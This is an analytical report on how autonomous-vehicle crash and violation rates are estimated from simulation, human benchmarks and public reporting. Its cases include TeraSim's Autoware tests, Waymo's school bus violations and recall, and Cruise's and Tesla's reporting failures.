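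The simulator also selects one nearby vehicle to drive more dangerously. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, it multiplies the manoeuvre's probability in natural driving by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. For example, a cut-in with a probability of 0.00001 and a crash chance of 0.2 scores 0.000002. The simulator adds up each vehicle's scores and makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for the vehicle with the highest total. The others keep driving naturally.

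The crash chances come from a model of human driving that stands in for the car under test. If that car has a weakness that human drivers lack, the simulator may not make the manoeuvres that expose it more frequent. The estimate is still correct on average as long as every relevant manoeuvre can occur, but it can vary widely from one test to the next. A crash from an unaltered drive has a weight of 1, so it counts as much as 10,000 of the cut-in crashes above. The result could therefore depend on whether one such crash occurs during the test.

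The correction also relies on $P$ being right. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the traffic model assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate, even if the simulator counts crashes exactly. Liu and colleagues build $P$ from recordings of real traffic and add human error by giving each simulated driver a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of different errors until the simulated crashes match crash statistics in number and type.

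### TeraSim's estimate for Autoware

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *TeraSim* to test Autoware Universe, a free driving system popular with researchers. TeraSim controls the surrounding traffic and can add hazards, each with a trigger and a probability. For example, a driver may fail to brake when the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres and at least 5 metres per second slower. A trained network adjusts how often hazards occur.

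Sun and colleagues gave Autoware's planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. They ran about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. They estimated a rate of $4.16\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. They give a rate of $1.86\times10^{-6}$ for an average human driver, or one every 540,000 miles, and conclude that Autoware's rate is about 2,000 times higher.

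The figure is for a planner with perfect information. The small driverless car in the previous section avoided every obstacle when its planner was given their true positions, but failed half its runs on the hard course when it relied on LiDAR. The complete Autoware system would therefore probably crash more often than its planner alone.

This test is also an easy one for the statistical method. Estimating a crash rate within 20 per cent takes about 96 unweighted crashes. At one crash every 240 miles, Autoware would reach that number after 23,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, while a car as safe as the human benchmark would need 52 million miles. Sun and colleagues, citing earlier work, say oversampling speeds up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times, and developers would need that speed-up for the safer car. A plausible crash rate for Autoware does not show that the weights would still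 give a reliable estimate for a car that safe.

The simulations were more clearly useful for finding faults. In one run, Autoware stopped completely after another car cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path around an encroaching car, and the developers fixed the fault. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. The last two failures were not collisions, so a crash rate would not include them.

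### What the human rate counts

Sun and colleagues give no source for the human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles, but it is very close to the 1.90 reported crashes per million miles in Kalra and Paddock's report. Adding an estimate of unreported crashes raises Kalra and Paddock's figure to 3.82. The TeraSim benchmark therefore almost certainly covers only reported crashes. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that US national crash data cover only the crashes that police report, which are the more damaging ones.

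Crashes in a simulator can be counted without police reports. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues sort Autoware's simulated crashes by impact speed, and the lowest band starts at 0 miles per hour. In a separate set of scenario tests, they count any physical overlap as a collision. Sun and colleagues don't state a minimum speed, so a bump that two human drivers would ignore probably counts as much as a serious crash.

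The two rates also seem to use different denominators. National crash rates divide all crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles, while Autoware's rate divides Autoware's crashes by Autoware's own miles. If two people each drive a million miles and collide with each other once, the first method gives one crash per two million miles and the second gives one crash per million. Correcting for this changes the comparison by at most a factor of two if no crash involves more than two vehicles.

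| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Autoware's rate is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' figure | 1.86 | 2,240 |
| Reported crashes, from Kalra and Paddock | 1.90 | 2,190 |
| All crashes, including estimated unreported ones | 3.82 | 1,090 |
| All crashes, per driver, with two vehicles in each | 7.64 | 540 |

All of these corrections together do not change the conclusion about Autoware. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates that 77 per cent of the minor crashes it studied go unreported. Even if the same share of all crashes went unreported, and each crash involved two vehicles, Autoware's crash rate would still be about 260 times the human rate.

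For a system close to human performance, the choice of benchmark would determine whether it seems safer than a human driver. If a system has 3 contacts of any severity per million miles in simulation, it seems 61 per cent worse than a human driver when compared with 1.86 reported crashes, but 21 per cent better when compared with 3.82 total crashes.

The type of road matters too. UMTRI notes that crash rates differ between motorways and city streets, and that national data on miles driven don't separate the two in enough detail. Autoware's test course had traffic lights, roundabouts and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, so the average crash rate over all US roads is probably too low a benchmark for it.

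Liu and colleagues' own estimate for Autoware shows how much such choices matter. They report $3.01\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile against a human rate of $3.00\times10^{-6}$ from Michigan's crash records, a ratio of about 1,000. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the first version of the work, already contained this result. The test had about 3,500 episodes and Sun and colleagues' had 6,000, but both took 936 hours, so the two papers may describe overlapping runs. The ratio is less than half of TeraSim's, more because the human benchmark changed than because Autoware's own rate did.

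Liu and colleagues also measured the crash rate of their simulated human drivers. It was 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the Michigan records. The match is good evidence that the calibration worked, but it isn't an independent prediction, because they had tuned the drivers' errors to crash statistics.

Comparing Autoware with these simulated drivers removes the difference in reporting thresholds if the simulator counts every contact for both. But the simulated drivers then make too few mistakes, because their contacts of any kind are matched to real drivers' reported crashes, which leaves out unreported ones. If their mistakes were twice as common, their crash rate would roughly double. Autoware's would double only if all its crashes required someone else's mistake. If half did, its rate would rise by 50 per cent, and the ratio of its rate to theirs would fall from about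 1,000 to 770.

### Simulated drivers who don't brake

A simulator can produce the right number of crashes and still misrepresent the seconds before impact. Suppose a car is approaching at 15 metres per second from 30 metres away. If its driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops after 28 metres, narrowly avoiding a crash. If the simulated driver instead accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the car arrives in under two seconds at almost 17 metres per second. The simulator then records a severe crash for the tested vehicle that an ordinary human response would have prevented.

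Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found this problem in two existing crash scenario generators, Strive and LD-scene. Vehicles in real crashes brake harder and harder over the last four seconds, but the other vehicles in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating into the conflict and showed little emergency response. They also left the drivable area more often than vehicles from CrashSim, Peng and colleagues' own generator.

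CrashSim starts with a recorded street scene. A vision-language model picks a plausible conflict for the scene, using US statistics on how common each type of crash is. The program then finds a similar real crash in a small library of reconstructions and adapts its timing to the new street. The adapted crash guides a traffic generator trained on normal driving, so that the simulated driver reacts to the danger before the impact, as in the real crash.

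CrashSim's scenarios matched real crashes more closely than those from the other two generators, both in how drivers reacted and in the mix of crash types. The comparison favours CrashSim because only CrashSim uses real crashes as templates. But the lack of braking in the other generators' scenarios is a clear defect that could mislead a developer. A planner might get a bad score for crashes that no driver could avoid, or a good score because the generator rarely produces the type of crash the planner handles worst.

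Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it. The planners differed more clearly on this set than on ordinary recorded scenes. The set doesn't provide a crash rate, because matching the proportions of different crash types doesn't establish how many miles pass between crashes.

They didn't test TeraSim, but Liu and colleagues' drivers could have a related defect. A simulated driver who ignores the other car until impact never brakes. Some real drivers don't either, but if too many simulated drivers behave this way, too many of their mistakes will end in crashes. The calibration would then make mistakes rarer to bring the number of crashes back to the official figure. Autoware would encounter fewer dangerous drivers than on a real road, and those it encountered would be harder to avoid.

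### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Evaluators can also count near misses, which are much more common than crashes. A standard measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by how fast that gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that the measure assumes both vehicles keep their current speeds, so in this example it is 2 seconds even if the driver behind is already braking hard.

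Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the other entering it, needs no such assumption. But the number of conflicts counted depends on the cut-off. Liu and colleagues cite research that treats values below 1 second as serious conflicts, while a widely used traffic-safety program uses a threshold of 5 seconds by default.

Measures such as time to collision are as exact as the crash count in a simulator, but on the road they depend on the car's perception. Suppose the true gap is 18 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. If the sensors overestimate the closing speed by 2 metres per second, the logged time will be 1.5 seconds. The error is worse when two cars move at nearly the same speed. With a gap of 3 metres and a closing speed of 1 metre per second, an error of up to half a metre per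 second either way gives anything from 2 to 6 seconds instead of 3.

Evaluators usually keep the lowest reading from each encounter, so a single noisy reading can cause a false alarm. If each of ten independent readings has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly falling below the threshold, 40 per cent of safe encounters will be logged as near misses. Failing to log a real near miss is more dangerous. If the car never detects a pedestrian, it has no distance to divide by a speed, so its log contains no near miss.

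A car can measure its own hard braking accurately, but when it brakes still depends on what it perceives. It may brake hard for a phantom obstacle when there is no danger, or fail to brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Better detection could even increase the number of hard stops, because the car would brake for people it used to miss.

To turn near misses into a crash rate, an evaluator has to know what share of them end in a crash. This share can vary enormously between situations, as Liu and colleagues' scenario tests of Autoware show even with exact measurements. They classified each run that ended without a collision by its safety margins, from aggressive to ultra-conservative:

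| Situation | Runs | Runs with an aggressive margin on the approach | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle drifts over from the next lane | 108 | 55 | 0 |
| Another vehicle merges into the roundabout | 222 | 118 | 102 |

About half of the runs in each situation had an aggressive margin, but only the roundabout produced collisions. Someone who estimated crash risk from near misses alone would have rated the two situations about equally dangerous.

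A substitute measure can also fail to register a crash. In two of the roundabout cases, Autoware passed in front of the merging vehicle and then slowed almost to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it from behind in all six runs. A measure of whether Autoware had braked hard enough gave inconsistent results in one case and classified its braking as cautious in the other. The measure was designed to detect too little braking, but braking caused these crashes.

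Near misses are probably most useful for comparing two versions of the same software on the same roads, because the share that end in crashes is less likely to change between versions. A share calculated from data on human drivers may be wrong for software that reacts faster but makes different mistakes.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* proposes measuring what fraction of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, without considering how often each scenario occurs. This avoids needing a realistic traffic model. But a car that is unsafe in 2 per cent of scenarios that almost never happen would score worse than one that is unsafe in 1 per cent of scenarios that happen every day. To turn this measure into a crash rate, the evaluator has to weight the scenarios by their probability, which requires the traffic model.

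### Comparing predictions with the road

The most direct test of a simulated crash rate would be to publish it before deployment and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. No developer seems to have done this publicly. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on the Mcity track in Michigan, where it drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars and crashed into them in several ways that were consistent with the simulation. But the real car, like the simulated one, received the true positions of the other vehicles, and a few laps aren't enough to estimate a crash rate.

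Real crashes can also serve as tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues list reconstructing scenarios from crash reports as an existing simulation method. A developer can rebuild a crash between human drivers, replace one of the drivers with its own software, and see whether the crash still happens.

Fatal crashes are a good choice for this purpose because nearly all of them are officially recorded. If the software avoids most of them, it would probably prevent many fatal crashes caused by human error, but the test can't show how many new crashes it would cause. A car that never speeds and always stops at red lights would prevent many of the reconstructed crashes, even if it sometimes stopped without reason on a motorway. Few crashes in the sample would have started that way, because human drivers rarely make that mistake.

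There are now enough road data to check a prediction about moderately serious crashes. TechSpot reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis and found 1.28 crashes per million miles that were serious enough for a police report. That is around 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within 25 per cent. At the average US death rate, human drivers would have had 0.55 deaths over the same distance, so these data could barely test a prediction about deaths.

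A fair comparison would also require leaving out simulated crashes too minor for a police report. A developer could do this simply by using Liu and colleagues' speed bands, for example by counting only impacts above 5 miles per hour. The cut-off would be approximate, because damage depends on more than speed, but it would be better than comparing every simulated contact with police-reported crashes.

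### UN rules on simulation credibility

Regulators have begun to require evidence that a simulator is fit for purpose. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also use validated virtual test environments and keep monitoring its vehicles in service. The virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

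The draft rules don't appear to set a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes an approach based on safety management instead of explicit performance figures, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. This seems sensible because simulated crash rates depend heavily on the traffic model and the definition of a crash. However, regulators will find it harder to judge this evidence than to check a number against a limit.

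An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations. For the Autoware tests, such a document would have to state that the planner received perfect information and that the human benchmark excluded unreported crashes. Both facts change how a regulator should read a claim that the software crashes 2,000 times as often as a person.

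Engineers can validate only some of the inputs to a crash rate on a test track. They can compare a car's measured braking distance with the simulated one, but they can't measure how often other drivers cut in or look away, because a track has no natural traffic. Monitoring cars in service could supply that information and test the simulator's predictions, if the manufacturer records minor contacts and miles driven as well as serious crashes.

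## Crash reports and traffic violations on public roads

### From a collision to a public record

A simulator records every contact between vehicles, but a collision on a public road is counted only if someone or something detects and reports it. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash partly from video. The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked, hit the child and stopped almost immediately. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency about the crash the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

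This is close to the best case for a road record, because the car's sensors, a remote agent, the child and the police could each have provided an independent report. A scrape against a parked car might be detected only by the sensors. The operator's staff would have to recognise the signal as a collision, the police would probably never attend, and an insurer would open a file only if the owner made a claim.

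The main public record of automated-vehicle crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving at least some of the time, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

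| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | Not reportable on this ground |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | Not reportable on this ground |
| Smaller property damage | By the 15th of the next month, but only in certain cases, such as when no other vehicle is involved | Not reportable on this ground |
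| Contact without any damage or injury, actual or alleged | Not a crash | Not a crash |

The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice rather than the day of the crash. Notice includes a media report or a customer's complaint, even if the company hasn't verified it. Under the original Order, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). Reports of minor crashes are now due by the 15th of the following month, so a company that learns of a scrape on 1 June has 44 days to report it, while one that learns of it on 30 June has 15. The latest month in the record will therefore usually show too few crashes.

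The 2025 amendment also added the property damage threshold for less severe ADS crashes. A chart that includes data from before and after June 2025 could show a drop in minor crashes even if the cars drove exactly as before.

### Crashes the Order misses

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that this is a particular problem for Level 2 cars. Most are privately owned, some send little data back to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data can therefore look more dangerous than one that relies on customers' reports, just because it learns about more of its crashes.

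Companies have also sometimes reported an ADS as a Level 2 system, or a Level 2 system as an ADS, and NHTSA is working with them to correct these errors. Two companies may report the same crash without giving enough information to match the reports. The published data do not include mileage, so they cannot show whether a large fleet with more crashes than a small one is less safe. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, which makes the reports harder for outsiders to check.

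These problems are smaller for a driverless taxi company, which owns its cars and can retrieve their recordings. But the Order requires companies to report only crashes. If a taxi drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing and hits nobody, the company does not have to report it.

### Who recorded Waymo's school bus violations

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. The bus also extends a stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. Georgia has similar rules, and in September 2025 a mobile-phone video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car failing to wait. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car approaching from a side street and stopping, then driving around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off.

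NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October. Its file listed one incident, taken from a media report. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Cameras in Austin, Texas, had already recorded several illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. The police discovered the pattern when they reviewed the video because of the Atlanta case. The district first wrote to Waymo on 29 October, when the cameras had recorded 12 violations, according to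 NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. In October, its engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped buses more often.

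So a bystander, the school district's cameras and the company's monitoring all recorded violations, and none of them supplied a complete list. Overlapping lists are useful because they allow an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the cameras record 12 violations in a month, the company's monitoring finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The monitoring found 8 of the 12 violations known from the cameras, a detection rate of two-thirds, which suggests a total of

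$$\frac{12\times 10}{8}=15$$

The two lists contain 14 different violations, so about one is missing from both. This estimate assumes that the monitoring is equally likely to find a violation whether or not a camera recorded it. If heavy rain made both records worse, the true total would be higher than estimated.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) sought the information needed for such an estimate. It required Waymo to state how the company first learned of each incident and whether it received a citation. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the denominator for a violation rate.

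### The software fault and the December 2025 recall

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall filing, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. A car with this release could stop correctly for a school bus, then drive on to clear the way because the system classified it as blocking the bus.

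The fix made the cars prioritize staying still for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 5 December the company said it would issue a recall (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), and it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles five days later. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated their software, so none had to go to a workshop. The company reported no collisions from the fault.

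The available counts differ because they cover different events and periods:

| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NHTSA, October 2025 | The Atlanta incident |
| 12 | Waymo, December 2025 | Citations linked to this fault, 25 September to 14 November |
| 19 | Austin school district, November 2025 | Violations on its bus cameras since the start of the school year |
| 24 | Austin school district, January 2026 | The same, up to mid-January |
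| 6 | Atlanta public schools | Violations they recorded |

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 videos from 19 August to 14 November. The earliest violations therefore happened before most of the fleet had the faulty release and may have had another cause.

In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five violations had happened after Waymo said on 5 November that it had updated its software. The district concluded that the updates were not working as intended. But the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of the five cars could still have had the old software. The district told Waymo to stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs,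 and Waymo refused.

The violations that followed are stronger evidence. In early December, Waymo tested two cars around seven of the district's buses for four hours. By mid-January, the district had counted five more violations than it had reported in its November letter. That is about one per school week if three of the weeks in between were holidays, compared with 1.5 per week in the autumn. With so few violations, the drop could easily be due to chance.

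### The remote agent who answered "No"

The violation on 12 January 2026 shows why a change to the driving software might not be enough. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a stopped bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

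A person made this labeling error, and the car acted on it immediately. The November fix addressed a car that wrongly classified itself as being in the way, so it might not have helped here. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem and expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

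Five human drivers also passed the bus. Three passed while the Waymo car was waiting, a fourth passed before the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car. NewsNation reports that the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations to all drivers since August 2025, compared with 19 violations by Waymo cars, or about one in 350.

That ratio doesn't show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. Waymo would match the average only if its cars made up about one in 350 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. Education Week (2026) quotes the company's safety chief as saying its cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly." That number is for the whole country, and it is unclear whether it includes encounters in which the bus was moving and nobody had to stop.

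### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own vehicles, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025 (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026).

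This is good evidence that the fix did not end the violations, but it doesn't show that they became more frequent or that the fix had no effect. Suppose NHTSA had identified 30 incidents from the 13 weeks before the fix and 40 from the 36 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about half. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

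NHTSA marked both its total count and the number reported by the manufacturer as confidential, according to the description of the filing in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The filing does list eight citations from the Austin district. The district counted 24 violations up to mid-January, 19 of them before the fix was complete. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the fix, so its count must include many from later months, other cities or Waymo's internal records. It may also include behaviour that would not lead to a ticket, because NHTSA's information request covered cars that passed a bus as its stop arm was starting to extend.

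Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is consistent with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened before April or led to no citation. Another violation happened in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

Citations miss some violations, as Waymo's first known case shows. But in Austin, if violations had continued at the winter rate of about one recorded per school week, the district's cameras would have recorded around 20 more between April and early November, excluding the summer holiday. Zero citations would then be almost impossible by chance. If the statement is accurate and the district kept recording and ticketing as before, the cars' behaviour in Austin has very probably improved. The statement is much weaker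 evidence of improvement in cities where few buses have cameras.

### A crash recorded as the wrong type

In the school bus cases, the violation could go unrecorded. A driverless car can also detect a collision but misclassify it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. They published their findings in January 2024.

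The Cruise car braked but hit the woman and ran over her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath. If the software had identified the collision correctly, the car should have stayed where it was.

A simple crash count would have been correct, because the car registered a crash. But the car misidentified the type of crash, and that error added to the woman's injuries. In the terms of the first section, the signal was accurate enough to score the event but not to control the car.

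Cruise's initial reports under the Standing General Order left out the dragging, although some Cruise staff already knew about it. Anyone who relied on those reports would have known about the crash but not what made it so serious. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Whether the reports broke the Order depends on when Tesla had notice of each crash, which is hard to determine if a fault kept the data from reaching anyone.

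Some of the reports arrived in a batch, and that kind of delay is difficult to correct for statistically. Suppose a manufacturer has 10 crashes a month, but a fault in its system delays every report for five months, and all of them are sent in the sixth. Counting by submission date would show no crashes for five months, then 60 in one month. Sorting by crash date gives the right history, but only after the batch arrives. Nowcasting, which estimates recent totals from the usual reporting delays, wouldn't help during those five months because the fault changed the delays.

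### Unreported crashes by human drivers

Records of human driving have larger gaps than those of driverless taxi fleets. In NHTSA's 2023 study of the economic cost of crashes, Lawrence Blincoe and colleagues estimated that the police have no record of about 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property. Correcting for the missing crashes multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1.47 and the damage-only rate by 2.5, which can change whether humans or driverless cars appear safer in a comparison of minor crashes. Suppose human drivers have 3 police-reported damage-only crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 5 according to its own complete logs. The fleet's rate appears 67 per cent higher, but after correction the human rate is 7.5 and the fleet's is 33 per cent lower.

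Injury comparisons are less sensitive to underreporting. If the reported human rate is 2 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet's is 0.6, the fleet has 70 per cent fewer before the correction and 80 per cent fewer after it. If the estimated unreported share were off by 10 percentage points, the corrected figure would still be between 77 and 83 per cent. In the damage-only example, the same error would put the fleet's advantage anywhere between 17 and 50 per cent.

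These calculations assume that the fleet's logs are complete. If the fleet recorded only 80 per cent of its minor contacts, its true rate in the first example would be 6.25, and its advantage would shrink from 33 to 17 per cent. An evaluator who corrects the human record for missing crashes should check the automated record too.

### Why severe outcomes are easier to count

Airbag deployment is unambiguous, and the vehicle's electronics register it. The car often needs a tow truck, somebody usually calls the police or an insurer, and a serious injury typically leaves a hospital record. The crash can enter the data through any of these routes.

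For example, suppose the vehicle's data reveal 90 per cent of severe crashes, the police record 80 per cent and insurers hear of 70 per cent. If these chances are independent, the share that all three miss is

$$0.1\times0.2\times0.3=0.006$$

or 0.6 per cent. For a minor contact, the three rates might be 50, 20 and 20 per cent, and 32 per cent of contacts would leave no record at all. In practice the chances are not independent, since a driver who hides a scrape from the police will probably also hide it from the insurer. That makes the gap for minor contacts wider.

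Minor crashes also require more judgement. Under the Standing General Order, the company has to decide whether the damage to property "is reasonably expected to exceed $1,000". One employee might expect repairs to a scraped bumper to cost $900 and another $1,100, and the crash could be reportable only under the second estimate.

Severe outcomes are rare, so comparing their rates requires many more miles of driving. Airbag deployments are a useful compromise because they are far more common than deaths and much harder to overlook than scrapes. But they provide little information about near misses or traffic violations.

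### Waymo's crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo has published the most detailed comparisons. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the Standing General Order and built the human benchmark from police records for the same cities. The outcomes included crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. They adjusted the human rate for unreported crashes only in the any-injury category. This is cautious, because counting any unreported human crashes in the more severe categories would raise the human rate and increase Waymo's advantage.

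Waymo had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because such crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 13 of them over the same distance, Waymo had about two. A count of two is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 crashes over that distance, and so with a reduction of between about 45 and 98 per cent.

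Insurance claims give a similar result and do not depend on police reports. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles, over which third parties made nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. For human drivers, the expected numbers were 78 and 26. Liability claims mostly concern crashes that someone blames on the insured driver, so they leave out many in which another driver hit the Waymo car. They can also arrive long after the crash, and the two injury claims were still open when the study appeared.

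Waymo employees took part in both studies, so independent checks would be useful, but ordinary counting errors cannot explain reductions this large. Even if Waymo had twice as many serious crashes as recorded, the reduction would still be 70 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's analysis of police-reportable crashes, described in the previous section, is more independent because Waymo did not produce it.

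A more fundamental problem is that the injury rate depends on how many people are on board, as well as on the driving. A driverless taxi has no driver to injure, and between trips it is empty. A driverless fleet could have the same collisions as a human-driven one and still have fewer injuries. That benefits the public, but it doesn't mean that the software avoids collisions better. Airbag deployments in any vehicle depend less on the number of people on board, so they are a fairer test of the driving.

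The results also combine many software versions. The school bus fault became common after one release, and these crash rates omit the resulting violations because no car hit anyone. A fault in a future release could cause collisions for weeks before it noticeably changed an average over tens of millions of miles.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to compare. Even if no deaths occur, a comparison requires 272 million miles of driving. NHTSA put Waymo's total at 100 million miles in July 2025, with about two million more each week. At that pace, Waymo would reach 272 million miles in about March 2027, or earlier if its fleet grew.
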